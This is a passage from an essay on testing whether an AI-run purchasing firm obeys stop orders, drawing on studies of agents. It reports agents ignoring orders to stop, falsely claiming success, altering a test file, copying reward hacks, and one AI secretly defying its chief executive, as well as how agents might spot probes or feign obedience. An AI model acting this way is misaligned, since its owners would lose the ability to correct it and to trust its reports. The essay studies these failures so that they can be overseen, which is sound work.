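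Wording can affect obedience as well as recognition. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted orders to stop into recorded histories of software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. In histories from real developers' sessions, the models failed to comply with 2.7% of plain orders to stop, but with only 0.3% of messages saying that the team had cancelled the task. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain orders. When a message said that their budget was nearly spent and that they must stop, some models treated it as a reason to finish quickly. If the owners' real orders give reasons and their probes don't, the probes measure the response to a different kind of order.

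An agent may also ignore an order because it doubts who sent it. Biyani and colleagues told agents who the trusted operator was and let them check a digital signature. On a set of command-line tasks, this cut the failure rate from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen and from 23% to zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It did not help DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose rate was 6.7% without the check and 8.5% with it.

Agents also fail if they obey orders from just anyone. When the researchers hid stop orders in files that the agents had to read, and gave them no way to check the sender, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Fable 5 stopped in one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week trial of agents with email accounts and other tools in a live laboratory, some agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners. The owners of the purchasing firm should therefore sign probes and real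 orders in the same way, and occasionally send an unsigned order that the firm should refuse.

Realistic surroundings help hide a test, but the order can still reveal it. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Real developer sessions scored 0.43 on average before the stop order and 0.79 with it. The second score was still close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a separate set of transcripts from ordinary use, while tests built on standard benchmarks scored 0.95 or more. These scores don't show what the tested models suspected.

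In the purchasing firm, everything around the probe is real, so an order that made no commercial sense would stand out. The owners can avoid this by choosing a probe that is useful anyway. If they want to know whether the firm can manage without Hartley, they can find out by ordering a two-week pause, which also tests obedience.

### From acknowledgement to changed purchases

The closest laboratory analogue of a probe order is a simulation in *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026). Three agents are making repairs when an authorized notice changes the goal to making deliveries. The simulation records separately when each agent receives the notice, acknowledges it, changes its own plan and first does work that serves the new goal.

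Kim and colleagues constructed three runs that look identical in a simple summary. In each, the team finished none of the required tasks and one agent acknowledged the notice. But in the first run, that agent carried on with the old work. In the second, a colleague who had never received the notice carried on with the old work, and in the third, an agent tried a forbidden shortcut, which the simulator blocked. The runs would also need different remedies, since better communication would help only the colleague who had missed the notice.

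Most of the agents in the study followed scripts. The researchers also tried a small language model, which never changed its plan when the goal changed. When they told it to acknowledge a notice, update its plan and pass the notice on, it acknowledged the notice three times in a row. But it also failed to finish the job when the goal stayed the same, so its failure to adapt is poor evidence about stronger models.

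For the purchasing firm, the owners could keep a similar log. The times here are invented:

| Event | Time after the order |
|---|---|
| The coordinating agent replies that the firm has stopped using Hartley | 1 minute |
| A buying agent gives another supplier an order that would have gone to Hartley | 2 hours |
| A second buying agent, which never got the message, places its last order with Hartley | 2 days |
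| An automatic repeat order goes to Hartley | 9 days |

An owner who measures only the time to the reply records a response time of one minute. But the first real change took two hours, and nine days later the firm was still buying from Hartley.

Repeat orders are a likely weak point. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions to reduce emissions for a time and then maximize profit. Several models that took over from a weaker one after the switch put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental shares they already held, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote an agent's standing instructions partway through, unannounced. Two of the models consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at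 once. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A pause also tests nothing unless there is something to interrupt. If the firm normally places k orders with Hartley in two weeks, at random times, the chance that it places none even though nobody has read the owners' message is:

chance of no orders = e^(−k)

If a firm averages one order a fortnight from a supplier, there is a 37% chance that it will look obedient even if it ignores the message. With five orders a fortnight, the chance falls to 0.7%, so the owners should pick a supplier that the firm uses often.

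### Asking the supplier

The firm's own account of what it did is not enough. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 AI agents' reports on real programming work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support. In a separate collection of disputed claims, the most common fault was overstating success.

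Outside checks may make reports more honest. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied AI agents in simulated customer service. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways, so the checking may not account for the whole gap. AI judges that read the transcripts were poor at spotting the false claims because they took confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

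The owners also shouldn't expect an open refusal. When Biyani and colleagues ran tests without a signature check, the agents kept working without objecting in 77% of the responses that failed to comply.

Replacing an agent during the two weeks can cause a different mismatch. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over from a model that had broken the rules by changing a test file. Astra disowned an earlier promise to edit such files, but it left the altered file in place and reported that all the tests passed. A new buying agent could similarly promise to respect the pause while its predecessor's repeat orders kept arriving.

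The owners can get better evidence by looking at bank payments, counting deliveries at the warehouse, and asking Hartley afterwards what it sold to the firm. Asking during the probe might reveal the probe, since Hartley's sales staff could mention the call to a buying agent. The owners should also check whether Hartley's parts are arriving through a wholesaler. The firm may be evading the order or may have read it too literally, so the owners need to decide beforehand whether buying this way counts as a failure.

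### What 90% compliance can hide

Even with these precautions, the firm may recognise some of the probes. Suppose that it recognises a share r of them and always obeys those, and that it obeys all other orders at a rate g. The owners then see:

observed compliance = r + (1 − r)g

If the firm takes 80% of probe orders for tests (r = 0.8) and carries out all of those, but carries out only half of the rest (g = 0.5), observed compliance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. The owners would think the firm carries out nine in ten of all its orders, including those it doesn't take for tests.

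The same 90% is compatible with very different firms:

| Share of probes recognised | Obedience to other orders |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

The owners don't know which row describes their firm, and they can't reliably find out by asking the agents which orders they took for tests. The formula also assumes that agents obey any order they recognize as a test. But an agent that sees a test as harmless might ignore it, as the hacking exercises suggest, and then the probes would make the firm look worse than it is.

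A firm that obeys 20 probes in a row could still be failing to obey up to about 14% of its orders, at 95% confidence. If it fails to obey a share f of orders, and each result is independent of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)^20, which falls to 5% when f is about 14%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 probes without a failure, or nearly five years at one a month, and the owners would probably have replaced the model several times by then. If the firm recognised 16 of the 20 probes, only the other four show how it treats ordinary orders, and four successes allow a failure rate of up to 53%.

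The 14% figure also applies only to orders like the ones the owners gave. Obeying twenty orders to pause a supplier is very weak evidence that the firm would obey an order to close its most profitable line of business or hand its accounts to a new manager.

### Varying the order and using real ones

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports two studies that audited AI agents against their written instructions. Compliance depended on whether a rule set a countable target, such as a limit of two sentences, or described a manner, such as not being too agreeable. Under the more strongly worded of two cautions against validating what users said, the agent still did so in 52% of its turns.

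The firm may follow an order that can't be checked by counting, such as "Take fewer risks with new suppliers", less well than one that can, such as a supplier pause. The owners could also vary their probes by asking the firm to start doing something, to spend less, or to send certain decisions to a person for approval. But spreading 20 probes over five kinds leaves only four of each, so the owners should favour the kinds that most resemble the orders they expect to need in a crisis.

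The hardest thing for a probe to imitate is the cost of obeying an order such as shutting down a profitable business, because a probe is inexpensive by definition. The owners can raise the stakes a little and see what changes, as with the £5 bonuses in the aircraft trials. They might first order the firm to pause a supplier it can easily replace, and later one whose absence makes it miss a savings target. If obedience falls as the cost rises, they have good reason to worry about expensive orders. Steady obedience would show only that the firm obeys when the cost is modest.

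Genuine changes of direction can serve as natural tests, as false alarms do in buildings, because there is no probe to recognise. If the owners order the firm to drop a supplier because its prices have gone up, they need only keep the same log as they would for a probe. But the firm might have dropped the supplier anyway, so the owners learn most about obedience from orders that go against what the firm was doing or had recommended.

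Comparing how often the firm obeys probes and genuine orders also gives a rough check on whether it recognises the probes. If it obeys 95% of probes but only 60% of comparable genuine orders, it probably recognises many of them as probes. The check depends on matching the orders closely, because the firm may obey fewer genuine orders if they are harder to carry out.

### How often, and what to say afterwards

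A probe may make the firm pay more for parts or receive them late, and it costs Hartley, which never agreed to take part, two weeks of sales. Frequent probes are also easier to recognise. As with fire drills, if 12 of the 15 supplier pauses in a year are probes, an agent can be 80% sure that any given pause is a probe. A few probes a year, among many real instructions, would cost less and be harder to recognise. But they would produce too few results for a precise estimate, so the owners have to get most of their data from genuine orders.

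After a probe, the owners should correct the fault without teaching the firm to pass the next probe. Suppose repeat orders continued because nobody had linked them to the list of approved suppliers. Linking them fixes the problem for every supplier and every future order. A note telling agents to look for repeat orders whenever the owners announce a two-week pause would mainly improve the result of the next probe. The owners can check which kind of repair they have made by trying a different probe order that depends on the same link, such as a spending limit.

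### Agents that copy one another

Agents can copy each other's disobedience, so it matters what the owners leave in the firm's shared records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier work, 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

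Catching the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

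Vaid also placed a cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the problems rather than the influence of neighbours, since on one problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These results may not apply to a purchasing firm. Every task was a programming problem, most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also spread less through written notes. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

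There is some sign that agents copy each other outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a shared message board. It is unclear how much the behaviour spread this way, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

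People in an evacuation also follow one another, but they can't use a file to pass a working method to hundreds of colleagues. If one buying agent gets round the pause by using a wholesaler and the accounts system approves the purchase, other agents may do the same. The owners should withdraw the approval quickly and consider deleting the example from the shared record, although Vaid did not test whether deletion works. Copying also weakens the statistics, because if 100 buying agents read the same record and all obey, the owners have something closer to one result than to 100.

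### Deception and replay

People in an office fire drill have little reason to deceive whoever is timing them, but AI agents might have one if they are pursuing something that the owners' order would obstruct. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulated company in which an AI system disobeyed the chief executive and secretly kept working. It tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed it helped a junior employee leak the evidence. It appeared to act on ethical grounds. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned against treating the simulation as a reliable prediction of behaviour in a real workplace.

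A firm that wanted to keep its freedom of action would do well to obey every minor order and save its resistance for an important one, so no number of supplier pauses would expose it. Similarly, Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would pass their own tests if it manipulated its operators into never asking it to stop. Failed probes are therefore more informative than successful ones. A firm that won't give up one supplier for two weeks has a problem whatever its motives, but compliance doesn't show whether a firm is obedient or merely patient.

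The owners of an AI-run organization can also repeat a probe under the same conditions, which fire-safety researchers can't do because office workers remember earlier drills. The owners can save the firm's memory and pending orders just before the probe, then rerun the same day with fresh copies of the AI systems that remember nothing of the earlier runs. They can change one word of the order, or its sender, and see whether the response changes.

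With 300 replays and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate drops to 1%, but only for that Monday. The firm might behave differently in a week when stocks were low. Biyani and colleagues allowed for this kind of variation by calculating their margins of error with each task, rather than each response, as the unit. The owners would do better to replay 30 different weeks ten times each. A replay also can't send real orders to Hartley, so somebody has to simulate the supplier's replies, and an agent may notice that they are artificial.

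### Honest probes

Deceptive tests may give an AI system reason to doubt even a genuine offer. People routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and developers control much of what the systems see, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that developers list the situations in which honest negotiation would be most valuable, and never deceive AI systems about those. It also suggests an "honesty string", a fixed phrase that developers would use only when telling the truth. The post accepts that testing AI systems on made-up scenarios is reasonable, despite the damage to trust.

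A probe order can be honest. The owners want the firm to stop using Hartley for two weeks, and they are entitled to ask. They would be lying if they said that Hartley was under investigation for fraud. If the agents later found out, they might give less weight to a true fraud warning, much as students stop believing a fire alarm. Giving no reason is safer than inventing one, as long as the owners sometimes give real orders without reasons too.

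The owners can also announce that probes will occur. They might tell the firm that a few of their orders each year are tests, that every order is binding either way, and that they will never invent facts to support a test. Afterwards they could say how many probes there had been but not which orders they were, since the agents would learn from a labelled list how to recognise the next one. For statements that the firm must be able to believe, such as a promise about its future, the owners could keep a separate channel and never use it for probes. They would have to use it sparingly, because if they sent every important message through it, the agents could assume that anything sent another way was probably a lie.

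The declaration may make the agents suspicious of ordinary orders, but current models already look for signs of testing, and an agent that knows how rare probes are has less reason to see one in every instruction. The declaration also lets the owners establish that tests are binding, so that ignoring an order because it looks like a test counts as disobedience. Without it, the agent could say that nothing was at stake.
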